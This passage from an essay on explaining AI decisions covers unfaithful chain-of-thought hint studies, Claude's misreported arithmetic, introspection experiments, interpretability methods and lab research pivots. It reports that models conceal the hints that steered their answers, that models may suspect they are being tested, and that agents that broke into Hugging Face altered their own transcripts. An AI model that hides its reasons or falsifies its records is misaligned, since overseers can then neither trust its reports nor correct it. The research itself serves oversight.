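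Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that even false reasons can be useful to the person who invents them. Instincts, habits and social norms guide behaviour without reasoning, and rationalisation turns the information in them into beliefs that a person can reason with. An infant who pulls back from a drop acts from instinct. If she then concludes that heights are dangerous, she has learned something true, although that belief did not cause her to pull back.

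Cushman cites an experiment as evidence that people come to believe their own rationalisations. Researchers tricked people into thinking they had chosen one holiday destination over another, and the people then liked the supposed choice more. Stafford replies that their ratings moved by only about 0.07 points on a six-point scale, or roughly 1 per cent. Even if Cushman is right, rationalisation benefits the person who does it, while anyone else who wants to know why that person acted still gets the wrong answer.

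### Planting a hint in a question

Researchers test a language model's explanations by introducing a possible cause of its answer, as Nisbett and Wilson did with the word pairs. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. Then they ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the answer changes to B, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

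In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added hints to the prompts they gave two models that are now long out of date, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0. One hint was a pattern in the worked examples before the question, where the correct answer was always option A. Another was a remark suggesting a wrong answer. Across 13 reasoning tasks, such hints lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Turpin and colleagues reviewed 426 explanations that supported the hinted answers, and only one mentioned the hint.

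The explanations changed to fit the answers. In one question, the model had to judge whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting from "outside the eighteen" was plausible. Without the hint, it wrote that the phrase refers to the 18-yard box and that the sentence was plausible. With the hint, it wrote that the phrase was uncommon in soccer and probably came from American football or golf, so the sentence was implausible. Someone who saw only the second explanation would have no reason to suspect that the position of earlier answers had affected this one.

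The models Turpin and colleagues tested had little training in writing out long reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models that had been trained to do this, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. The researchers used six kinds of hint, including a user's stated opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and a message implying that someone had obtained the answer without permission.

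A model's answers can vary from one run to the next even if nobody changes the question, so some switches to the hinted answer happen by chance. Let *p* be the share of questions on which the model moves from another answer to the hinted one, and *q* the share on which it moves between two answers that are both unhinted. With *n* options, the estimated fraction of switches that the hint really caused is

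α = 1 − *q* / ((*n* − 2)*p*)

Suppose there are four options, *p* is 20 per cent and *q* is 4 per cent. The 4 per cent is spread over two options, which suggests that about 2 per cent of answers would have moved to the hinted option anyway. That is a tenth of the 20 per cent that moved there, so α is 0.9. If the model mentioned the hint in 27 per cent of all these switches, the corrected rate is 27/0.9 = 30 per cent.

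After this correction, Claude mentioned the hints it had used 25 per cent of the time on average, and R1 39 per cent. Both rates were lower on harder questions. The texts that left out the hint were long enough to include it, and Claude's were longer on average than those that mentioned it. Chen and colleagues also found that training a model to get more answers right made its reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

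Measurements from 2026 vary much more. Richard Young's *Lie to Me* repeated the test on twelve reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, and found rates from about 40 to about 90 per cent. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. A companion paper compared three ways of deciding whether a text had mentioned the hint. On the same roughly 10,000 texts, they gave overall rates of about 70, 74 and 83 per cent, and ranked some models differently. A difference of a few points between two studies therefore means little, but the gap between 40 and 90 per cent is too large to dismiss this way.

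Leaving out a hint is also a less serious failure if the model could use the hint without writing anything down. Copying a professor's suggested answer, for example, takes almost no reasoning. In August 2025 the evaluator METR ran a similar test with clues that took several steps to work out. When a clue was too complicated to use without written reasoning, the models almost always wrote the reasoning out. Ericsson and Simon found a similar limit in people, whose reports are most reliable for the steps they attended to.

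Researchers can also test a model's written reasoning by changing it. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then checked whether the final answer changed. If it didn't, the answer probably didn't depend on that part of the text. On most of the tasks they studied, larger models' answers depended less on the written reasoning. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their more capable models do more reasoning that they don't write down. These findings are some of the more direct evidence that opacity can grow with capability, although they concern only what a reader can learn from the text.

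### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In the hint experiments, researchers know one cause of an answer because they planted it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), from Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, compares a model's explanation with its whole calculation. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95 without writing out any steps. When they asked how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

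Using methods that trace how activations in one part of a network affect those in another, the researchers found no carrying. They found two paths that ran in parallel:

- An approximate path combined "about 36" with "about 60" and produced a sum of about 92.
- An exact path used only the last digits. It contained a component that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that favours answers ending in 5.

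The two paths give the answer only when combined. Suppose the approximate path narrows the sum to the ten numbers from 88 to 97. Of these, only 95 ends in 5. The same reasoning works for any sum, because ten consecutive whole numbers always include each final digit once. The approximate path therefore only needs to be accurate to within a few units, and the exact path doesn't need to compute the tens.

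Claude's explanation is a rationalisation, but it also justifies the answer, because anyone who follows the steps will get 95. The researchers suggest that the mismatch comes from training. The model learned to explain addition from texts that describe the method taught in school. It learned to calculate by having its parameters adjusted until its answers were right, and nothing in that process required its method to match its explanation.

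If Claude had written out the columns before answering, the result could have been different. A model produces each word partly from the words before it, so a written "carry the 1" can become part of the calculation. Although Claude's account of this unwritten calculation was wrong, the experiment doesn't show that its written arithmetic never affects its answers.

Other models use methods equally unlike the one taught in school. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers as points on a helix, a curve shaped like a coiled spring. Adding then works like turning the hand of a clock. Researchers at Goodfire describe an addition module that solves several smaller problems at once. For 6 + 8, it computes the sum's remainder when divided by 2, which is 0, and when divided by 5 and by 10, which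 is 4 in both cases. The network then combines these results. None of these methods is obvious, but each can be described in a few sentences, so a model's calculation can be explained even when the model's own explanation is wrong.

### Whether models can observe themselves

Two experiments from 2025 suggest that when models report accurately on themselves, it is not always by luck, as it would be if they only imitated human explanations.

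Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained versions of GPT-4o to choose between options such as flats, loans and holidays, using weights that the researchers had picked at random and never stated. One version might give a lot of weight to a flat's ceiling height and very little to its size. The researchers then asked each version how much weight it gave to each attribute. The correlation between the reported and actual weights was about 0.5, where 0 means no relation and 1 is a perfect match. Training on examples of accurate reports raised it to about 0.75, and the improvement carried over to decisions outside those examples.

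This meets Nisbett and Wilson's main challenge, because the weights were random, so nobody could have guessed them from general knowledge about flats. But it doesn't show how the models arrived at their reports. A model might have worked out what it would choose in a few imagined cases and inferred the weights from those choices, much as a person might learn she is impatient by noticing how she behaves in queues.

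In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025), Anthropic tested for something closer to direct observation. Researchers recorded the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, such as writing in capital letters. They added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. With the most favourable settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named the right concept in about 20 per cent of trials. It reported none in 100 trials without an injection. In the successful trials, it reported the injection before writing anything about the concept, so it can't have inferred the answer from its own text.

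A second experiment in the same paper resembles the one with the switched photographs. The researchers inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into one of the model's replies and asked whether the model had meant to write it. It usually said the word was an accident. But if they had also added the pattern for "bread" to its earlier activations, it more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Its answer therefore depended partly on those activations and not just on the visible text. It was still wrong to say it had intended the word, because the researchers had put it there.

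A success rate of 20 per cent is far too low to rely on in decisions about someone's loan or medical treatment, but it rules out the strongest sceptical position, that a model's reports about itself are never connected to what happens inside it. These results are more than a year old, and later models may do better or worse.

### The double-standard argument

Zerilli and three colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that people expect fuller explanations from AI than humans can give. When a judge or a loan officer explains a decision, she usually names the one or two factors that seemed most important and briefly defends them. She can't describe the processes in her brain. Much of her decision may have depended on hunches, or on how well dressed the applicant was, and her stated reasons may be a rationalisation. Yet official reports on AI often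 treat access to a system's inner workings as the ideal.

Zerilli and colleagues object to giving up accuracy for a kind of transparency that nobody requires of people. They don't oppose a right to explanation, and they accept that deep networks perform better than more readable methods but are harder to inspect. They want explanations of AI to use what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means describing a system as if it had beliefs and goals. For a car insurer's model, that would mean explaining how much the driver's age, experience and trips at night had counted, or which change would have lowered the premium.

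Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* with the case of Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed in 2018, killing all 189 people on board. From the intentional stance, the aircraft's control software "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. This description is accurate but does little to help anyone trying to prevent another crash. They need to know that the designers had let the software depend on a single sensor, which failed. Engineers can change a design much more easily than anyone can change a brain, and they are responsible for what they build. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI should by default meet a higher standard than people wherever it can do so without an unreasonable burden.

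They add that some networks may not fit the intentional stance. Suppose an image classifier relies on the seventh power of one pixel's value multiplied by the cube root of another's. No ordinary belief corresponds to that quantity, so a statement about what the network "believed" would misdescribe it. They think only an explanation of the design is possible in such cases.

Their first argument works better than their second. The flight software followed rules that people wrote, so investigators could explain its design once they had access to it. A trained network's "design" may be little more than its training procedure and a list of parameters. A refused applicant would learn more from hearing which inputs affected the decision, and explaining that doesn't require attributing beliefs to the network.

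Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people may be just as opaque as AI but denies that their opacity is equally dangerous. Hill argues that human brains work in much the same way from one person to the next, and that people have had a long time to learn how they go wrong. AI systems differ widely, change fast, and may reach decisions that no person would consider. Hill mentions the risks of catastrophic behaviour and of new, better-hidden forms of discrimination. Hill somewhat overstates the case by calling human decision-making "safe", but some of its faults are well known. Courts have rules about conflicts of interest because everyone knows that judges may favour their relatives, while nobody has a comparable list of faults for a newly trained network.

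The comparison with people therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Zerilli and colleagues draw. It is unreasonable to reject a system merely because it can't fully explain its own workings, since judges can't fully explain theirs either. But this doesn't show that the kind of reasons judges give are sufficient, either for machines or for judges themselves.

### Finding causes without asking

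In all these studies, researchers discovered that an explanation was false by finding the real cause another way. Nisbett and Wilson compared how often people chose stockings in different positions. Chen and colleagues added and removed hints. The researchers who studied Claude's addition traced the calculation inside the network. The evidence that people and models misreport their reasons therefore doesn't show that the reasons can't be found.

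Observing people from the outside isn't enough to explain their behavior accurately. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they predicted the effects of their own experiments no better than their subjects reported them. Most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect, and many they expected to have no effect did have one. They did better than their subjects only after running the experiments.

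Economists have used randomised experiments to find discrimination that employers might deny or fail to notice. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported sending about 5,000 invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago, with the names assigned at random. CVs with names common among white Americans got about 50 per cent more replies than those with names common among Black Americans. This was strong evidence about employers as a group, but it couldn't show why any particular applicant had heard nothing, because an employer who has already seen a CV can't judge it afresh under another name.

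The invented lender could check whether a postcode mattered to one applicant by rerunning her file through the model with a different postcode, even if the model's explanation never mentioned postcodes. If the model's answers vary by chance, the lender can run her file many times with each postcode and compare the approval rates.

The hard part is knowing what to change. Turpin and colleagues knew about the hint because they had put it there, but an investigator studying a real refusal doesn't know its causes in advance. The model's own explanation can help, even if it is often unfaithful. The investigator can start by testing the factors it names, as long as she also tests others.

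## Evidence from inside neural networks

Researchers can change any number inside a neural network, not just its input, and run it again as often as they like. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their answers, depends on this access. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. They judge understanding of a network's mechanisms by whether it lets people predict the network's behaviour, even on unfamiliar inputs, or achieve practical goals, such as controlling the network more precisely.

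One way to find a candidate part is to look for activations that correlate with a named concept. Suppose a simple formula, called a probe, can predict from the activations of a lender's network whether an applicant lives in a flagged postcode. The network then contains that information but may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues point out that probes detect correlations rather than causes.

Researchers can test whether the network uses the information by changing its activations. Suppose a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and a researcher suspects that a certain group of neurons carries information about the city. She runs the Colosseum sentence and records those neurons' activations. Then she runs the Eiffel Tower sentence and replaces the same neurons' activations with the recorded values. If the model now answers "Rome",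 and overwriting other neurons doesn't have this effect, she has good evidence that this group carries the information about the city.

An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, a later layer often compensated. A part can therefore matter even if removing it doesn't change the answer, just as removing either of the two marks against the invented lender's applicant did not help him on its own.

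### A small network that researchers almost fully explained

Neel Nanda, who now leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, published the best-known success with colleagues in 2023. They trained a small network to do modular addition, in this case adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and giving the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 and 50 give 37. The network had more than 200,000 parameters, and they trained it on 30 per cent of the possible pairs. It memorised those pairs first and started to get the others right only much later.

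The researchers found that the network treats the numbers as positions on a clock face with 113 hours. It turns each number into sines and cosines, and combines them with the school identity cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, which gives the position of the sum. It then scores every possible answer *c* with roughly this formula:

score(*c*) = sum over *k* of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

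Here *k* sets how many times the numbers wrap around the clock face. The network used five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5, because every cosine equals 1, and an answer that is off by one scores about −2. With *k* = 1 alone, the right answer would score 1 and the same wrong answer 0.998, so the network needs larger values.

A formula that fits the outputs might not be what the network computes, so Nanda and colleagues tested it by deleting information at particular frequencies (values of *k*). Deleting any of the formula's five frequencies made the network's errors much larger, while deleting all the others made them slightly smaller. The formula also accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores.

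This network became easier to describe as it became more capable. The clock method developed gradually during training, and the network later lost the parts that stored memorised answers. But modular addition has an exact mathematical solution, and most uses of language do not. The explanation also doesn't cover every network that learns the task. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in a network's design could lead it to learn a different method.

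### Neurons with several jobs

Larger networks looked much less orderly. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an Astral Codex Ten post, describes a neuron in an image network that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic because they seem to have several unrelated meanings. Someone who knows only that this neuron is active can't tell whether the network has detected a cat or a car.

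The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. If each neuron stood for one concept, a network with 1,000 neurons could represent only 1,000 concepts. It can represent more if each concept is a pattern across many neurons and the patterns overlap only a little. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied this in very small networks. In one case, the networks had to compress five concepts into two numbers. When each concept appeared only rarely, the networks represented the five as directions in a plane, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

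The network detects each of the five concepts by measuring how far the activations point in its direction. If only the first concept is present, at strength 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from each and setting negative results to zero leaves only the first concept. But if the first and third are both present, their readings fall to 0.19 and the reading for the second rises to 0.62, so the network detects only the second, which is absent. If each concept appears on 1 per cent of inputs, two or more coincide on about one input in a thousand, so the network can represent three extra concepts and still make mistakes only rarely.

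Superposition would strongly support Weinberger's argument, since a network that packs its concepts tightly can do more but is harder to interpret. The LessWrong post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that polysemantic neurons alone don't prove that superposition occurs. Two neurons might represent one concept when both their activations rise, and another when one rises and the other falls. Each neuron then responds to both concepts, even though the two neurons have room for both without any overlap.

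Researchers tried to undo the packing with a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* applied to language models in 2023. It turns a list of activations *h* into a much longer list of features *f*, and then calculates a reconstruction *ĥ* from those features. Training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(|*f*₁| + |*f*₂| + …)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one concept, which a person can identify by reading the texts that activate it.

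These reconstructions leave a lot out. In 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced the real activations with the reconstructed ones, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The Anthropic researchers who traced how Claude adds 36 and 59 also relied on learned features, and they wrote that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The missing part might be noise or a large number of rare concepts, and nobody could tell which from the reconstruction error alone.

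### Goodfire's case against superposition

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped find some of the best-known polysemantic neurons, proposed as a working hypothesis that he and other researchers had misread them. His main example is InceptionV1, an early image network with almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He retrained it at the same size and on the same data, using ordinary improvements that developers had since introduced to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

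He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. Superposition predicts that a small network will pack unrelated things together. But in his small networks, a neuron covered a broader category, such as many kinds of car, and in the large ones several neurons split that category. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says he now interprets the cat-and-car neuron as responding to a V shape that cats and cars share.

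Cammarata also revisits a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and they took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to retrieve. He now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. If so, the original interpretation fails a basic causal test, because the stored information couldn't affect the output.

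These results count against the claim that greater intelligence makes a system more opaque. If that were true, changes that helped a network learn should have made it harder to interpret, but in this case they made it easier. However, InceptionV1 only sorts photographs into categories, and a language model does far more.

For language models, Cammarata contrasts two numbers. In a 2023 OpenAI project that he started, about 1.7 per cent of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related ones, and that he doesn't yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. (A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so each neuron has a positive and a negative pole.)

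The two numbers measure different things. In GPT-2, an older and smaller model, 5,203 of 307,000 neurons (1.7 per cent) had a short automated explanation that captured more than half the variation in their activity. A neuron can have one job and still fail that test if the explanation is badly worded. Counting poles also raises the newer figure, because a neuron with two unrelated jobs, one for each sign, counts as two poles with one job each. Cammarata warns that the percentage depends on where researchers set their thresholds. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to steam engines and voyages in general, and researchers have to decide whether that is one job.

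Better tools explain part of the change. An automated tool listed unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron because it used only the preceding text and missed that the neuron often activates when the next word is "boat". Cammarata also tracked neurons through training and saw their functions expand. One first responded to the letter pair "iy", then also to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself" as well, which doesn't contain that pair. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think these functions were unrelated.

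MIT Technology Review reported several sceptical replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's inner workings. Nobody has an agreed way to measure such a percentage, but Hilton's estimate and Cammarata's 90 per cent can both be reasonable if Hilton was referring to what whole models do and Cammarata to single neurons. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much.

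testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire used. An explanation of a neuron is most useful if it predicts what the neuron does in unusual situations, such as nonsense text or a malicious prompt, because those are the situations in which people most want a warning. A neuron that looks tidy on ordinary web pages may not look tidy there.

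Goodfire also has money at stake, since it sells interpretability. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed acquiring or partnering with the company, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But the essay contradicts the company's earlier message. In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Goodfire's chief executive promoted sparse autoencoders as a way to resolve superposition, a diagnosis Cammarata now thinks was wrong. Researchers can check much of this themselves because Qwen3-32B is open.

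### From the parts to the whole

Even if Cammarata's 90 per cent is correct, a list of neurons and their jobs doesn't explain what a model does with them. The lender that adds up 2,000 small facts has the same problem, even though each fact has a clear name. In the modular addition network, a label on every neuron would have been of little use without the formula that connects them. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

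His colleague Curt Tigges and others addressed part of this question in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They used a model that sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. In the chosen experts, they kept only the 320 strongest of 4,096 neurons and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, its error in predicting text, rose by just 2.9 per cent.

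*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) objected that these figures came from a single model and that the test had left one always-active expert untouched. With that expert counted, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons, not 8. The paper then measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep for each token if the loss could rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest models in each of four families.

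| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the larger model had 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rose. This is some of the best evidence that a full account of a prediction gets longer as models grow, even if every neuron in it has a name. The comparison is somewhat biased against the larger models, because their loss starts lower and a rise of 2.9 per cent therefore allows them less additional error.

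Answering a particular question doesn't require all 286,000 neurons. Gao and colleagues' sparse networks had small circuits for simple tasks such as closing a quotation, and a refused applicant might need to know about only one factor. But someone has to find the relevant neurons and test whether the others matter.

### Turning activations into text

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs) skip the list of parts and describe a model's activations in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained them in repeated cycles of four steps:

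1. The target model reads some text, and the researchers record its activations *h* at one layer and one token.
2. A copy of the target model, the verbaliser, receives *h* in place of a word in a fixed prompt, and writes a description of it.
3. A second copy, cut off at that layer, receives only the description and calculates a reconstruction *ĥ*. This copy is the reconstructor.
4. The training program measures the distance between *h* and *ĥ*. It adjusts the reconstructor to shrink the distance, and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that led to small distances.

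Untrained copies write nonsense, so the researchers first train both of them on summaries of the text that another model has written. They score the result as

1 − (average squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*) / (variance of *h*)

Always guessing the average activations scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Initial training on summaries brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the reconstruction misses 30 per cent of the variation in the activations.

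A good score doesn't guarantee that the description is true. The training rewards any text that helps the reconstructor, so the two copies could in principle develop a code that people can't understand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the useful information is probably in the text's ordinary meaning.

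More seriously, they found that the verbaliser's descriptions included invented details. For example, it described a passage about Korean historical records as mentioning a particular chronicle, which the passage didn't mention. Such false claims were common, and they did not become rarer as the reconstruction score improved. Claims were more reliable when they were broad claims about the subject of a text, or when they recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

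A reader can check a claim about the text against the text itself, but not a claim about what the model was "thinking". *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the verbaliser can invent the thoughts that people want to monitor, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which claim. The verbaliser is itself a language model, so it could produce a plausible story, as Claude did when it said it had carried the 1. A description of activations therefore needs its own test of faithfulness.

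Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran such a test by editing a description and observing what the model did next. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it". The description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout, changed related words to match, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. When they added it strongly enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the edit worked only about half the time.

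A second test is more convincing because the edit didn't contain the expected answer. The researchers asked the model for an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions of its activations mentioned it. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the difference to the activations, the model gave odd numbers much more often than it did after a random change of similar size. This is good evidence that the description identified something that affected the answer, though it doesn't confirm the rest of the description.

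NLAs have also helped researchers find causes they could confirm by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as if the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, and later found some in which the question had been translated into English but the answer was still in its original language.

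Claims about whether a model suspects it is being tested are the hardest to check. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer but didn't. Its written reasoning didn't mention a test, but the NLA descriptions did. Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so the researchers checked whether the descriptions changed when the belief plausibly should. The descriptions mentioned testing less often when the scenarios were more realistic. Among 50 ordinary coding sessions, the method flagged two, both conversations about designing tests.

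### Two teams give up on complete explanation

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to working on specific safety problems, and would measure its progress on tasks with a clear result. Neel Nanda said in an interview the same year (*Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*) that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He saw no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the robust guarantees that some people want.

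The team had practical reasons too. In March 2025 it had reported that sparse autoencoders were worse than simple probes at detecting unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests. In his 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet could tell that it was being tested. In that work, adding a direction to the activations had worked better than more complex methods.

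Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey wrote on 3 December 2026 that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but now favoured work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was going well enough for Anthropic to use such tools in its monitoring, though they were not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Lindsey also gave reasons unrelated to whether complete explanation is possible. Models had carried out real cyberattacks and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company needed to find out why. It also expected models' written reasoning to become less informative, which made reading their activations more urgent.

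Neither team claims to have proved that full explanation is impossible, but their experience is evidence that it is very hard, since both had skilled researchers, full access to leading models and years to try. However, their new standard of success favours methods that produce results soon. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories before they existed, least of all by considering only plans that would produce results within ten years. The explanation of the modular addition network might also have failed this standard, because it had no immediate use.

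Both teams gave up on explaining a very complex system completely in terms people can take in. The mathematical results on description length had already made that aim doubtful. Neither team gave up on causal explanations of particular behaviours, and Anthropic's team is now doing more of that work. The changes of direction therefore support Weinberger's claim that people can't follow everything a capable model does, but they don't rule out finding out why it did a particular thing.

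A model can sometimes seem opaque because nobody has examined its internals. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, outside investigators spent six days at the company and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that the agents had researched how to alter those transcripts, and that the investigators found successful alterations in roughly 7 per cent of those they evaluated. The investigators couldn't rerun the main model, and their 91-page report never mentions activations. Henry concludes that the model looked unreadable because it "went unread". He accepts that this wasn't only a choice, because the Google DeepMind team had found that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act over long periods in complex environments.

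## Superhuman results that people could or could not understand

People who ask for an explanation of a machine's discovery may want to know why it holds or how the machine found it. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen published formulas for multiplying two 2-by-2 tables of numbers with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight. Anyone who knows school algebra can expand the formulas and confirm that they work, without learning how Strassen thought of them. If a neural network had produced the formulas, they would be just as easy to check, even if nobody could understand its activations.

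A result can be open to inspection even when the process that found it is opaque. How much this helps depends on the kind of result. A proof contains the grounds for believing it, but a chess move or a decision to refuse a loan does not. Someone who wants to know why the move or decision was right has to study the system or find another way to test the answer.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

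AlphaZero plays chess far better than any person, but a record of its games doesn't show why its moves are good. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, which PNAS published in 2025, looked inside the program for ideas that strong players lack. They recorded its activations along two lines of play, one that it preferred and one that it considered and rejected. If *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations at the same depth in the two lines, a concept is a list of weights *v* for which

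*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every depth, with as many of the weights as possible equal to zero. Such a list picks out something that is stronger in the better line. It has no name, so the researchers could show what it meant only by collecting positions in which it applied.

Some of these concepts might be useless to anyone but AlphaZero, and others might already be familiar. To test whether a concept could be taught, the researchers took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that didn't find the right moves in the collected positions. They trained it on some of the positions, tested it on others, and kept the concept only if the training helped. They also dropped concepts that they could construct just as well from activations on human games.

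Four top grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions illustrating several of the remaining concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, then tried new positions illustrating the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

Four people are enough to refute the claim that nobody can learn what AlphaZero has learned, provided that they really learned it. But even if studying made no difference and each player was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would improve by luck one time in sixteen. No comparison group of grandmasters practised without seeing AlphaZero's choices, so part of the gain may have come from getting used to the task. The players were also all grandmasters, so the result doesn't show how a club player would do.

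The grandmasters learned from examples, which is also how people usually pass on tacit knowledge. A player who chooses AlphaZero's move more often may still be unable to say why it is good. The study is therefore better evidence that people can acquire a machine's skill than that they can explain it.

Go provides a much larger sample. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016, and within a few years professionals could run similarly strong programs on their own computers. In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. By this measure, professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also played previously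 unseen moves more often, and those moves became better.

Some of this improvement may be memorisation. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues studied about 750,000 professional moves and found the largest improvement early in the game, where players can prepare by copying a program's choices. In such data, a player who has memorised an opening will look the same for the first few dozen moves as one who understands why it works.

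### Simpler versions of an AI's proof

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results that one of its models had obtained in mathematics and neighbouring fields. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs so far.

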